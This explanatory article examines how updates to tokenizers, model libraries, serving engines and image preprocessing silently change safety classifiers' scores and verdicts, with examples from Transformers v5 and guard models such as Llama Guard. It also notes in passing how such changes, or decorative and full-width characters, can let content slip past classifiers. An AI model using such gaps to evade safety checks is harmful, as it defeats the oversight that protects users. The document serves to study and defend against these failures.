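# Unnoticed changes in safety classifiers after software, tokenizer and hardware updates

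## What a safety classifier is, and what counts as a silent change

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model used to decide whether content is harmful or whether to block a request. Companies run these models on social-media posts and on messages to and from chatbots. Researchers run them on thousands of test replies to measure how often a chatbot misbehaves. A classifier consists of more than its weights, the large file of numbers produced by training, although people often speak of the weights as the classifier. Software has to turn text into numbers before the model can process it, a chip has to do the arithmetic, and a rule has to convert the result into a yes or a no. An update to any of these other parts can change the result for a message even when the weights file stays identical.

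### From text to verdict

A safety classifier decides whether to pass or block a user's message. Its neural network cannot process text directly, so a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces and replaces each piece with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind the widely used Transformers library, gives the example of "Hello world", which becomes the two token numbers 9906 and 1917. Within the tokenizer, a normalizer may lower-case the text or clean up its spaces and Unicode characters, a pre-tokenizer makes a rough split, the main algorithm finds the pieces in the vocabulary, and a post-processor adds special tokens that mark the beginning and end. If the model expects a conversation, a chat template first wraps the message in markers showing whose turn it is. All these rules are stored in tokenizer files and library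 code, and if one of them changes, the network may receive a different sequence of numbers for the same text.

The network then multiplies and adds, layer after layer, until a few output numbers remain. A serving engine, such as vLLM or llama.cpp, is software that runs a trained model and answers requests. It schedules the network's calculations and often processes several requests together in a batch. The engine calls kernels, small programs that perform one operation on a particular kind of chip. Chips hold numbers to a limited precision and round the results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The library version, the engine's settings, the batch, the number format, the driver and the chip can affect the order or the rounding.

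The model produces a raw number, z, which a formula converts to a score between 0 and 1. The last step produces the verdict by comparing the score with a threshold that someone has chosen. The execution environment is everything besides the weights and the input that affects the output, from tokenizer files to hardware.

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, a study of ordinary text classifiers for tasks such as sentiment and topic, write most of this path as one formula:

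p = N(E_c(θ, P_c(x)))

Here x is the text, θ the weights and c the environment. P_c builds the token numbers and their layout, E_c runs the network on them, and N turns the results into probabilities. The environment affects both what the network receives and how the arithmetic runs. In their experiments, altering the represented input changed labels across a wide range of confidence, while altering execution alone changed them only where the two leading classes were nearly tied.

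### Scoring classifiers, guard models and judges

The simplest kind of safety classifier returns scores. For example, OpenAI's free moderation service returns one overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm, such as harassment or self-harm (OpenAI, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026). A developer can act on a flag or set a private threshold on the scores.

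A guard model is a safety classifier built from a language model, and it writes its verdict as text. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for this purpose. The model's input contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation and an instruction. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token. After "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories. The probability of the first token can also be used as a score.

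Later guard models put more of the decision outside the weights. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a model that answers "Yes" or "No". Its scoring code takes the k most probable first tokens, sums the probabilities of all variants of each word, and compares the two sums, so k is part of the environment. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a class for controversial content that counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode, so changing one setting reverses the verdict on all such content. The gpt-oss-safeguard models go further and write out a chain of reasoning about a policy that the operator supplies. They are slow, and OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) explains that the company uses smaller classifiers to choose which content a similar internal model assesses. A changed verdict from a small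 classifier can therefore determine whether the large model runs.

Judges label replies in an evaluation, for example as complying or refusing. The Center for AI Safety's *HarmBench-Mistral-7b-val-cls* takes a description of a harmful behaviour and a chatbot's reply, and outputs yes or no. Its outputs matched human labels on 93% of its makers' validation set, compared with 67% for Llama Guard.

A published safety figure can depend heavily on the judge, even when the chat models and their replies stay the same. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight judges on the same 1,040 replies, which two Llama chat models had given under an automated attack. The attack's measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges agreed on 928 replies, so the differences came entirely from the other 112. The rate also depended on the cutoff. On one judge's scale of 1 to 5, counting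 scores of 3 or higher as successes gave 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

Much of the evidence on changing safety behaviour concerns chat models' own refusals rather than guard models or scoring classifiers. It makes sense to study them all together because a chat model's refusal to help with a crime has the same effect as a classifier's block, and sometimes there is no separate classifier. Guard models are also language models and run on the same engines as chat models, so an engine update that alters refusals gives some reason to check guard models too.

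It does not show how large the effect on a guard model will be. Llama Guard gives its safe-or-unsafe verdict in one token, whereas a refusal is a passage of text in which changing an early word affects every word after it. The reply also has to be labelled, often by another model. For example, OpenAI used language-model graders when it tested how gpt-oss-safeguard behaves as a chatbot. An apparent change in refusals may therefore come from the chat model or from the labeller. OpenAI also warns in its moderation guide that a refusal can itself trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so a refusal is not simply the opposite of a flag.

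### Margins and thresholds

Suppose a classifier computes its score as 1/(1+e^-z) and blocks any message that scores 0.5 or more. A message with z = 0.02 scores 0.505, so the classifier blocks it. After an update to a numerical library, the same message gives z = -0.03, which lowers its score by just over 0.01 to 0.493, and the classifier lets it through. If the message had started at z = 3, the same change in z would have lowered its score from 0.953 to 0.950, and the classifier would still have blocked it.

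The distance between an input's score and the threshold is its margin. A verdict can flip only if the score moves at least as far as the margin. Kasa and colleagues prove a version of this rule for any number of classes, which reduces to the one above for two classes and a threshold of 0.5. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, saw this pattern in chat models answering multiple-choice questions. After compression, answers changed more often where the probabilities of the top two options had been close.

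Safety work may be more exposed than such tests suggest. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examines probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. According to the paper, safety probes run at low false-positive rates on harder material, where margins are smaller. This is an expectation about safety probes, since the experiments covered two other binary tasks.

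The margin is hard to interpret for some guard models. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before it answers were zero or one. A score of 0.999 from such a model is weak evidence that its verdict is stable, because the model may reason differently in another environment.

Small random disturbances flip verdicts in both directions, but a systematic shift can flip them all in one. Suppose an update lowers every z by 0.5. A message that used to score 0.55 now scores 0.43 and passes, as does every other message that used to score between 0.5 and about 0.62. Every flip is from blocked to passed, but the order of the messages from least to most suspicious does not change.

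The ROC-AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), one of the most common measures of a classifier, depends only on the order of the scores. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Subtracting 0.5 from every z does not change any of these comparisons, so the ROC-AUC stays the same. An engineer who monitored only the ROC-AUC would see nothing wrong, even though they would need to lower the threshold to about 0.38 to restore the old verdicts.

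It therefore helps to report both kinds of measure. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall, for behaviour at the chosen threshold, and the area under the curve for the ability to tell the classes apart. A classifier can also rank inputs well but give unreliable probabilities. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest guard models at classification, but their confidence estimates were less reliable.

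### Defining a silent change

A silent change is a change in a classifier's scores or verdicts on the same inputs that comes from the execution environment or a supplier, raises no error, and goes unnoticed by the people who rely on those outputs. The definition includes suppliers because customers of hosted services cannot see the weights or the environment, and the supplier may replace both.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) describes a clear case of silent change in decision models, which pick one option from a fixed list, such as the intent behind a customer's question. Version 5.16.1 of the Transformers library chose among three kernels for one type of layer according to which software packages it could import, with no notice of its choice. Installing a package was enough to change the kernel. Switching from the fallback kernel to one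 of the others changed 10 of 2,400 decisions in a 9-billion-parameter model and 14 in a 27-billion-parameter one. The study did not cover safety classifiers, but ordinary classifiers built on the same library can also change unexpectedly. In *Inconsistent GPT2Model results between transformers versions*, the owner of a distilgpt2 classifier described how its scores shifted after a forced upgrade.

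Three other things can look like a silent change. One is run-to-run variation, where the same model gives different outputs for the same input in an unchanged environment. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted servers with identical settings and found that no decisions differed under llama.cpp, while between 0 and 22 out of 2,400 differed under vLLM, depending on the model, the number format and which two server instances they compared. They treat this variation as a defect to repair and never pool it with the effects of deliberate changes. Anyone who finds 20 changed decisions after an update needs to know how many would have changed without it.

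Deliberate retraining differs from a silent change because the operator changes the weights on purpose and can test the result before release. However, when a supplier deliberately retrains a hosted classifier and its customers do not notice, the change is still silent for them.

The messages users send can drift while the classifier stays the same. New slang or a news event can raise the share of blocked messages even if every old message would still receive its old score. Rerunning a saved set of old messages helps distinguish this drift from a change in the classifier. If their outputs have stayed the same, the cause is probably a change in the traffic.

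Under this definition, a bug fix is a silent change if it alters a classifier's outputs and the operator does not notice, even if every altered verdict is an improvement. The operator chose the threshold and measured the error rates on the old outputs, so those records no longer describe the classifier in use. *DepRadar* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing how library fixes affect dependent programs, notes that Transformers frequently fixes defects that degrade numerical accuracy without causing a crash. One such defect could make a model's attention output unstable for users who had switched on a faster routine and left a scaling setting unspecified.

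A change that appears only in release notes is harder to classify. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as one that materially affects what users experience without corresponding public disclosure. Under this definition, an undisclosed change to a safety classifier counts even if the underlying model's weights stay the same, but an update with proper public notice does not. The definition suits the paper's question of what outsiders can check about a provider.

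A release note may tell an operator that a default has changed even though nobody has worked out which verdicts will change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) observes that release notes for hosted language models describe general improvements and do not address a particular user's constraints. OpenAI's moderation guide states that the company plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and that policies built on its scores "may need recalibration over time", but it does not specify when scores may change or by how much. If a silent change is one that nobody has noticed, an announced change is still silent for an operator until someone connects the announcement with the outputs. There may be little other sign of it. The review *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) gives an example in which the same few lines of code train a classifier before and after a library changes a default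 parameter, and no exception, compilation error or failed test marks the difference.

A score that moves without changing a verdict is also a silent change, because outputs include scores, but it is not a flip. It matters because other people may apply different thresholds to the same score. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with a risk score from 0 to 100 and suggests blocking from 20 upwards in a strict deployment, 40 in a moderate one and 60 in a loose one. If an update lowers a message's score from 45 to 35, the verdict changes only in the moderate deployment, which now lets the message through.

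### Flips, churn and net shift

A flip is a verdict on one input that differs between two environments. Churn is the share of inputs whose verdict flips, in either direction. Net shift is the change in the overall rate of a verdict, after flips in opposite directions have cancelled. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 saved messages through a classifier before and after an update:

| | Unsafe after | Safe after | Total before |
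|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe before | 165 | 35 | 200 |
| Safe before | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total after | 205 | 795 | 1,000 |

Forty of the 1,000 messages flip from safe to unsafe and 35 flip the other way. Churn is (40 + 35)/1,000, or 7.5%. Net shift is (40 - 35)/1,000, or 0.5 percentage points. A dashboard that tracks the share of blocked messages would show only a small rise, from 20.0% to 20.5%, even though 75 messages were classified differently. A paired statistical test can assess whether the imbalance between 40 and 35 is larger than chance would explain, but its result does not affect the churn.

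The table does not show whether the classifier got better or worse. Accuracy has fallen by 7.5 points if all 75 new verdicts are wrong, risen by 7.5 points if all are right, and risen by only 0.1 points if 38 are right and 37 are wrong. Opposite changes cancel out in accuracy, as they do in the blocking rate. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) explains that, for compressed models, the rate of flips between right and wrong is the sum of the right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right rates, while the change in accuracy is the difference between them.

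The word "churn", meaning the share of inputs on which two versions of a classifier differ, comes from work on retraining. In *Launch and Iterate*, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues gave the example of a classifier with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91%. If the successor keeps every correct answer and adds some, the two differ on 1% of inputs. If all the successor's errors fall on inputs the old version got right, they differ on 19%. Cormier and colleagues also note that churn is easy to measure on real traffic because it requires only the two sets of outputs, not correct labels.

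Many improved and worsened decisions can cancel out, leaving a model's overall score almost unchanged. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) quantized reward models, storing their numbers with fewer bits. Reward models score chatbot replies for quality, so they resemble scoring classifiers in form, though not in task. In the most striking case, accuracy went from 88.41% to 88.38%, but 60 of 2,985 decisions got worse and 59 got better, a churn of 4%. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested a 4-bit copy of their larger decision model on 31,275 questions and found that its score changed by a net six, while 436 decisions got worse.

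Gains and losses nearly balance, even though a model that is mostly right has more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Dutta and colleagues suggest an explanation based on their multiple-choice tests, which again involved chat models and general knowledge. Wrong answers tended to have smaller margins, so compression changed them more often. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. Enough of the changed wrong answers became correct to offset most of the losses.

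Dutta and colleagues count a flip only when an answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so their figures need some care when compared with others. With two possible verdicts and a fixed correct label, this counts every changed verdict, but with four options it leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those would have raised their counts by 20 to 40%.

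## How tokenizer updates change what a classifier reads

Unlike a rounding change, a tokenizer update can change the token numbers that a classifier's network receives. Experiments by Kasa and colleagues showed that this can flip a verdict even if its margin was large.

### The stages of tokenization

Each stage of a tokenizer works on the output of the stage before it, so a change in the normalizer, the first stage, can affect all the others. If an update stops the normalizer from lower-casing text, "HELLO" and "hello" no longer share a token number, and a classifier trained on lower-case text receives tokens that rarely appeared in its training data.

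The subword algorithm never builds a token across a split made by the pre-tokenizer, so a different splitting rule can change the tokens even when the text and vocabulary stay the same. In a 2024 discussion, *use_fast=False tokenizer broken*, a user gave the string ".wizards.NOT.RELEASE.APPLICATION" to two implementations of the tokenizer for Mistral AI's language model Mistral-Nemo. One returned four tokens, each a full stop joined to the word after it, while the other separated every full stop and returned eleven tokens. A reply traced the difference to an old pattern in the splitting step.

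Byte pair encoding builds subword pieces by merging common pairs of characters, while Unigram gives every piece a score, the logarithm of its probability, and picks the segmentation with the highest total. If "prize" scores -9, "pri" -6 and "ze" -7, Unigram keeps "prize" whole, because -9 is higher than the total of -13 for the two shorter pieces. If an update removes the entry for "prize", the word becomes two tokens.

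The tokenizer then looks up each piece's number, and implementations can differ here too. According to the documentation of Keras' *XLMRobertaTokenizer*, the original code for XLM-R, a multilingual model from Meta, changed some of the numbers assigned by SentencePiece, Google's tokenization library. Keras makes the same changes for compatibility. A port without them would split text into the right pieces but send some wrong numbers to the network.

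In Hugging Face's example, the tokenizer converts "hello world" to the numbers 9906 and 1917, and the post-processor adds a special token at each end, giving 1, 9906, 1917, 2. Many scoring classifiers compute their result from the network's output at the first position, which normally holds the start token. If that token is missing, the first position holds an ordinary word instead. Some serving engines cause a related problem by inserting a start token of their own.

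### Full-width letters with and without a normalizer

Chinese and Japanese text sometimes contains full-width Latin letters, which are as wide as a Chinese character. "ｆｒｅｅ ｐｒｉｚｅ" looks like a widely spaced "free prize", but computers encode its letters as different characters. Many SentencePiece tokenizers include a character map, a table that replaces these letters with ordinary ones. SentencePiece applies the map before it learns a vocabulary, so the vocabulary normally contains no full-width letters.

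Take an invented vocabulary in which "▁free" is 812, "▁prize" is 2954, "▁" alone is 5 and the unknown token is 0. The sign "▁" stands for a space, and this tokenizer also puts one before the first word. The full-width message then produces the following input:

| Tokenizer | Token numbers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| With the character map | 812, 2954 | 2 |
| Without the map | 5, 0, 5, 0 | 4 |
| Without the map, but with byte fallback | 5, twelve byte tokens, 5, fifteen byte tokens | 29 |

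Without the map from full-width letters to ordinary ones, each run of unfamiliar letters becomes a single unknown token. The classifier receives the same four numbers for any two full-width words, so it cannot distinguish an offer of a prize from a greeting. Byte fallback avoids this loss by encoding each unfamiliar character as its bytes, which takes three tokens for a full-width letter. This preserves the information, but in a form that may be rare in the classifier's training data.

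The same message in ordinary letters produces the token IDs 812, 2954 under all three tokenizers, so a test on ordinary English would show no difference between them.

### The rebuilt tokenizers in Transformers version 5

A fault of this kind occurred in early 2026 in Transformers, the library many developers use to load open classifiers. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* reports that the library is installed more than 3 million times a day.

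Version 4 of Hugging Face's Transformers library had two tokenizers for many models, one written in Python and a faster one in Rust. The two did not always behave the same way, which Hugging Face said led to "subtle bugs", and the developers maintained a growing set of tests to check that they agreed. Version 5 replaced each pair with a single tokenizer and dropped those tests. This removed one source of disagreement, but it also removed a second implementation that might have helped reveal errors.

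The rebuild also changed how the library assembles a tokenizer. A model's repository usually contains a file that lists the tokenizer's steps. In version 5, a class for each kind of model declares the steps in code, and a loader called AutoTokenizer selects the class. If the class lacks a step, or the loader selects the wrong class, the tokenizer can differ from the published one without any error. The developers encountered this problem before the final release. According to their notes for a release candidate, copied by the tracking site NewReleases, the library now enforced the class named in a model's files, but most of those names were wrong, so they used a generic class wherever they could.

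Version 5.0.0 of Transformers followed in January 2026, with 1,200 changes since the previous minor release, according to NewReleases' *Transformers v5 release notes*. Many of the announced changes are easy to notice. For example, a program that looks for certain settings in their old place stops with an error. The notes also list models that now share a tokenizer class, such as MT5, a multilingual model that uses the class written for the related model T5. Sharing reduces duplicate code, but a step missing from T5's class is also missing for MT5.

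On 26 February, the Hugging Face developer Arthur Zucker (2026) listed "a few issues we did not catch" in *Auto detect wrong mapping models*. T5-like models had lost SentencePiece's character map, and the tokenizer class for Gemma, Google's family of open language models, lacked a rule for splitting text at spaces. His proposal remained a draft, but a linked commit of 4 March included the relevant changes. The commit's messages also mention work on the tokenizers for XLM-R, NLLB and mBART, three multilingual models from Meta.

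Version 5.3.0 came out the same day (overctrl, 2026). In the release notes, copied by NewReleases, the developers explain that Unigram tokenizers had lacked the character map, and that they had run "an overall v4 vs v5 regression test" and fixed what they had missed. They do not name the first faulty version, but the rebuild arrived in 5.0.0 and the repair in 5.3.0, so the fault probably affected versions 5.0 to 5.2, for more than a month. According to NewReleases, a February release in between included a change titled "Update ModelType for Unigram tokenizer", which gave no indication that the character map was still missing.

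The Gemma fault may not have changed any token numbers. Gemma's normalizer replaces every space with a marker character before the splitting step, so a rule about spaces would have nothing to split. The script in Zucker's proposal could not show whether the numbers changed, because it compares the lists of steps in two tokenizers, not their output. The March commit added a script that does compare output, apparently on a collection of computer code and on XNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in 15 languages.

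Several public safety classifiers belong to the families involved. Google built its ShieldGemma guard models on Gemma, and the multilingual version of Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, is based on XLM-R. Meta's Prompt Guard, which looks for attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, is based on a multilingual version of Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3. DeBERTa-v3 also uses a Unigram tokenizer, so the wording of the release notes might cover it, but the commit's messages do not mention it. Whether a particular classifier was affected depends on its tokenizer files and on how the operator loads them. For example, vLLM's developers were still working on the move to version 5 in late March, after the repair, so guard models served through vLLM had probably kept their old tokenizers throughout.

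Neither the release notes nor the pull request compares any classifier's verdicts before and after the repair, so they give no basis for estimating how many flipped. It is also uncertain whether the repair made verdicts better or worse, because it restored the original input for classifiers trained under version 4 but changed the input for any classifier whose training or threshold selection took place under version 5.1.

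Fixes to tokenizer selection continued after version 5.3.0. NewReleases' *Release v5.8.0* lists corrections for two kinds of DeepSeek model, one of which named the wrong tokenizer class in its files. In June, NewReleases' *Patch release v5.12.1* reported a fix for choosing the Mistral tokenizer when a separate package, mistral-common, was installed. The developers had announced a new minor version every week, and by 6 November they had reached 5.22.2, according to Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026). An operator who always installs the newest version may therefore get tokenizer changes many times a year.

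### Faults in patches, conversions and ports

Small updates can also alter tokens. Version 4.57.2 of Transformers fixed an issue with some Mistral tokenizers, and one of its commits corrected the pattern matching for Tekken, Mistral's newer tokenizer. CodSpeed's *Performance History* reproduces the release notes for this version and the next, 4.57.3. In the 4.57.3 notes, the developers reported a hidden bug in loading models from local files and announced that they would withdraw 4.57.2, so anyone who had installed it for the tokenizer fix had to change versions again. The Tekken correction did not apply to the HarmBench judge described earlier, which is based on Mistral 7B and uses an older tokenizer.

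Converting a tokenizer from one format to another can also remove a step. In the forum thread *Fine-Tuning DeBERTa Produces Non-Results*, a user training a two-class text classifier on DeBERTa-v3 received a warning from Transformers. The converted tokenizer lacked the original SentencePiece tokenizer's byte fallback, so it could produce unknown tokens where the original would have produced bytes. Another participant replied that this was only a warning, and it was not what had stopped the classifier from learning, since a lower learning rate solved that problem. But the classifier had now been trained with unknown tokens in those places. If a later version of the library restored byte fallback to match Microsoft's original tokenizer more closely, the classifier would start to receive byte tokens it had not been trained on.

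Developers who rewrite a tokenizer in another programming language have to reproduce every step. In June 2026 Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, proposed code that would let Microsoft's .NET library load Unigram tokenizers from Hugging Face's format (*Add public SentencePieceTokenizer factory methods for Unigram from vocab list and tokenizer.json*). Human reviewers found several faults:

- The code read the character map but dropped any other normalizing steps, such as replacing repeated spaces, without an error.
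- It switched byte fallback off for every model, whatever the model's file specified.
- For one multilingual model it mistook the comma for a special token, so the tokenizer could never output a comma.

The original tests passed because they used a single model, whose only normalizing step was the character map and whose special tokens had conventional names. The reviewers caught these faults before the code was merged, so they never reached a working system. In a later round, one reviewer noted that Copilot's code still ignored unfamiliar splitting rules, and called this the riskiest gap because it failed silently.

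Other software has also had problems with the character map. TransformersPHP's *Releases* list a fix for a bug in its version of the map and a change to read the map correctly. Debian's *CHANGELOG.md* for Hugging Face's own Rust library records earlier fixes to the map, the conversion of SentencePiece files and Unicode handling. OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models, stores a ready-made copy of the Unicode tables, which a developer must regenerate by hand after a SentencePiece update. Two programs can therefore load the same classifier and tokenizer file and still produce different tokens.

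The files themselves can change too. In *Revert inadvertent config, tokenizer updates*, Aarsen undid an accidental update to a published DeBERTa classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The update had changed the configuration and four tokenizer files but not the weights. Some of the changes were harmless, such as a shortened comment at the top of the list of merge rules. The main tokenizer file was too large for the website to display its changes, so the page does not show whether any text received new token numbers. Anyone who downloaded the latest copy between the accidental update and its reversal would have received different files under the same model name.

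Owners also change tokenizer files on purpose. In *Align tokenizer with mistral-common*, Rocketknight1, a Hugging Face employee, proposed new tokenizer files for a published Mistral model so that its tokens would match those of Mistral's own software. A correction like this still changes the model's input for everyone who tested it with the old files.

### Longer token sequences and lost text

A tokenizer change can affect text that it tokenizes exactly as before, because it can change how much of the input fits within the classifier's maximum length. Every classifier has such a limit, which is 512 tokens for the DeBERTa classifier that Aarsen restored. A common setting cuts off the end of longer texts and classifies the rest.

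Suppose a message takes 460 tokens, including special tokens, and 10 of them represent 30 full-width letters near the beginning. After an update removes the character map, byte fallback turns those letters into 90 tokens, and the message grows to 540 tokens. The last 28 no longer fit within the classifier's 512-token limit. If they contain a threat, the classifier never receives it, even though the threat is in ordinary letters, which the tokenizer handles as it did before the update.

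This problem affects some languages more than others. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023) describes how characters outside the Latin alphabet often need several tokens each. Chiu (2026), in *TokLens*, compared 24 tokenizers across 15 languages and also found stark disparities. A message that already takes more tokens than its English translation is closer to the token limit, so a smaller increase in tokens is enough to cut off its ending.

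The rules for cutting long text can also change. Version 5 removed a special workaround for T5's maximum length, and version 5.3.0 fixed faulty cutting and padding of batches for LayoutLMv2, a model for scanned documents (NewReleases). A setting also determines which end of the text to cut, so with the same tokens and the same limit, a classifier may read either the beginning or the end of a long message.

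Guard models usually accept much longer inputs, but their input also contains instructions. In Llama Guard's format, the request for a verdict comes after the conversation, so cutting the end of the input would remove the request first. Many serving engines reject inputs that are too long, so the operator at least receives an error.

### Exact differences that an English test can miss

In ordinary use, a tokenizer matches text against rules and looks up numbers in a table, so the same text, files and library version always give the same token numbers, whatever the chip and whichever other requests arrive with the text. If two versions give different numbers for the same text, the tokenizer or its settings have changed. An operator can test for this by comparing the numbers, without running the network or using statistics to rule out run-to-run variation.

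The comparison is exact only for the texts it includes. A character map doesn't change unaccented English letters, so a million ordinary English messages could get identical token numbers from versions 5.2 and 5.3. The map affects full-width letters, the half-width characters in some Japanese text, certain forms of Arabic letters, and the joined "ﬁ" in text copied from PDF files. It also affects the decorative letters that people use in social-media names and that spammers use to get past word filters.

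Testing on random samples of real traffic helps, but the samples can still miss rare characters. If one message in 1,000 contains an affected character, a random sample of 1,000 messages has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing none. Even if the sample includes one or two and the classifier gets them wrong, the average accuracy will barely change. The effect may also fall mostly on one group of users. The overall blocking rate could stay the same while the classifier handles one language's messages much worse than before.

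## Changed defaults in model libraries and serving engines

A default is the value a program uses when the user leaves a setting blank. Developers usually change defaults to gain speed or fix a bug. The new value is also valid, so the program raises no error and still returns a plausible score. Some defaults, such as the prompt template, an inserted start token or the method of resizing images, affect what a classifier's network receives. Others, such as the attention routine and its treatment of padding, affect the calculation. Still others, such as a repetition penalty, affect the choice of words in the output.

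### A distilgpt2 classifier and its padding

In the 2025 forum thread *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user described a classifier built on distilgpt2, a small language model. After security flaws forced an upgrade to Transformers 4.48.0 or later, the same model gave different scores for the same input. The user did not say what the classifier was for.

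The cause was the padding. Networks process text in blocks of equal length, so software extends short texts with padding tokens. The user's code padded each text on the left to 12 tokens, which put nine padding tokens before the three tokens of "Model output changed". A mask of zeros and ones marks the positions the model should ignore.

The user printed the network's output at each position under both versions. The outputs agreed to about four digits at the three real tokens but differed at the padding positions. For example, the first number at the first padding position changed from -0.135 to -0.051.

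These positions have no correct output. In the attention calculation, each position takes a weighted average of information from the positions it may look at. The weight of position j is

w_j = e^(s_j) / Σ_k e^(s_k)

where s is a relevance score and the sum runs over the permitted positions. A GPT-2 model lets each position look only at itself and earlier ones. A padding token on the left has nothing but masked padding to look at, so the sum is empty and the formula gives 0/0. Each routine has to put something in its place. One that masks positions by adding a huge negative number to their scores ends up with equal scores, and so gives every position the same weight. Another may return zeros. With padding on the right, the problem would not arise, because real words would come before it.

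Classifiers built on GPT-2 usually read only the last position, which holds a real token under left padding, so their scores would not have changed. The user had added a separate scoring layer, which must have used the padding positions too, perhaps by averaging all twelve positions. If so, padding made up three quarters of the average for a three-token text and none of it for a text that filled all twelve positions. Scores for short messages would have changed most, and a test on long messages would have shown no change.

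The distilgpt2 user first noticed the difference between Transformers versions 4.39.2 and 4.48.0, then narrowed it to the change from 4.41.0 to 4.42.0. An early suggestion about differences between single and batched inputs did not help. John6666 (2025) then pointed out that SDPA, a faster attention routine, had become the default. Transformers selects a routine automatically unless the user names one, as fxmarty (2023) explained in the code review, and the distilgpt2 user had not named one. Explicitly requesting the older routine, "eager", solved the problem.

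The problem came back a few months later, when new security requirements forced a move to version 4.52.3 or above. In *Inconsistent GPT2Model results between transformers versions*, the user reported that the padding outputs had changed again since version 4.50.0, even with "eager" set. John6666 replied that the developers seemed to have changed the mask and attention code considerably, although the release notes did not mention it. A patch meant to restore the old mask code had no effect, and nobody in the thread identified the exact change.

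The user concluded that the new version handled masks correctly and that rebuilding the classifier on it would be best in the long term. But the effect on performance was too big to ignore, so in the meantime the user settled for version 4.51.3, which still met the security requirements. Naming the attention routine had protected the classifier from a change in the default routine, but not from changes to the code of the named routine. Staying on an old version also works only until another security flaw requires an upgrade.

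### Ignored settings and a new number format

Transformers also silently ignored two GPT-2 configuration options when it used SDPA or FlashAttention, another fast attention routine, according to the commit *Fix GPT2 attention scaling ignored in SDPA/FlashAttention*. Both options change how the model scales its relevance scores before it computes the weights. One divides the scores by the layer's number. Without it, scores in the twelfth layer are twelve times too large, and attention concentrates on fewer words. Models with the usual settings were unaffected, because the fast routines already apply the usual scaling. For a model that relied on the unusual options, the switch to SDPA would have changed the outputs, and the fix would have changed them again.

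Version 5.0.0 of Transformers also changed the default number format. The library used to load models in a 32-bit format unless the user chose another. It now keeps the format in which the owner saved the model, according to the release notes copied by NewReleases. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes how the library reads the format from the model's configuration file or, if none is given there, uses the format of the first suitable weights in the model file.

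A classifier saved in 16 bits may therefore run in 32 bits before the upgrade and in 16 bits after it. Its weights are the same in both cases, since the 32-bit format can hold every 16-bit value exactly, but the chip rounds intermediate results more coarsely in 16 bits. The 32-bit format has 23 bits for the fractional part of a number. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, has only 7, according to *vllm wrapper*, a guide from the MTEB benchmark for embedding models.

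An operator can avoid the new default by specifying a format, but for a time Transformers silently ignored the requested format for the text part of some models that also handle images. The commit *Honor a concrete dtype in AutoModel for composite checkpoints* fixed this bug.

vLLM's developers found another numerical change after the move to version 5, this time in an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. Developers can make a safety classifier by training a small scoring layer on such numbers, so a change in the embeddings would reach its scores. In vLLM's *Upgrade to Transformers v5* (2026), the developers list a test of GTE, a family of embedding models, that they had switched off because of a "Numerical regression with transformers v5". They give neither its size nor its cause.

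The GTE test failure may have involved more than ordinary rounding. noooop (2025) proposed a sentence-similarity task for testing vLLM's embedding models because small changes in implementation or number format moved its score by less than 0.0001. If the GTE test uses the same task, rounding alone is unlikely to have made it fail.

### Image resizing

Many image classifiers accept only one size of image, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so software has to shrink most pictures first, and the resizing method changes the picture the network receives. Suppose a row of pixels has one white pixel (255) in every four, with black (0) between them, and the software shrinks it to a quarter of its length. Plain bilinear resizing computes each new pixel from the two old ones nearest its centre. If both are black, the whole row turns black. Antialiasing averages over a wider stretch of the row and gives a dark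 grey of about 64.

Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, used to resize the same picture differently depending on how it was stored. It antialiased images from PIL, a common Python image library, but by default did not antialias tensors, the arrays of numbers that PyTorch works with. *Change the default of antialias parameter to True* (NicolasHug, 2023) explained that the tensor routine did not support antialiasing at first, and that when the developers added it, they left it off by default to keep existing users' results the same. PyTorch's *Resize* announced that version 0.17 would turn it on by default for tensors too, and warned that the old difference could significantly affect a network's performance.

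The size of the effect depends on the model. NicolasHug (2022), in *Evaluate models accuracy when using inference transforms on Tensors*, tested five general image classifiers trained on antialiased images. When tensors were resized without antialiasing, four models lost between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and the fifth gained 0.04. ResNet-50, for example, fell from 80.8% to 79.8%. With antialiasing on, every model came within 0.03 points of its accuracy on PIL images. The new default should therefore help most classifiers trained on antialiased images, but an operator who had chosen a threshold using the old tensors would still see some scores change.

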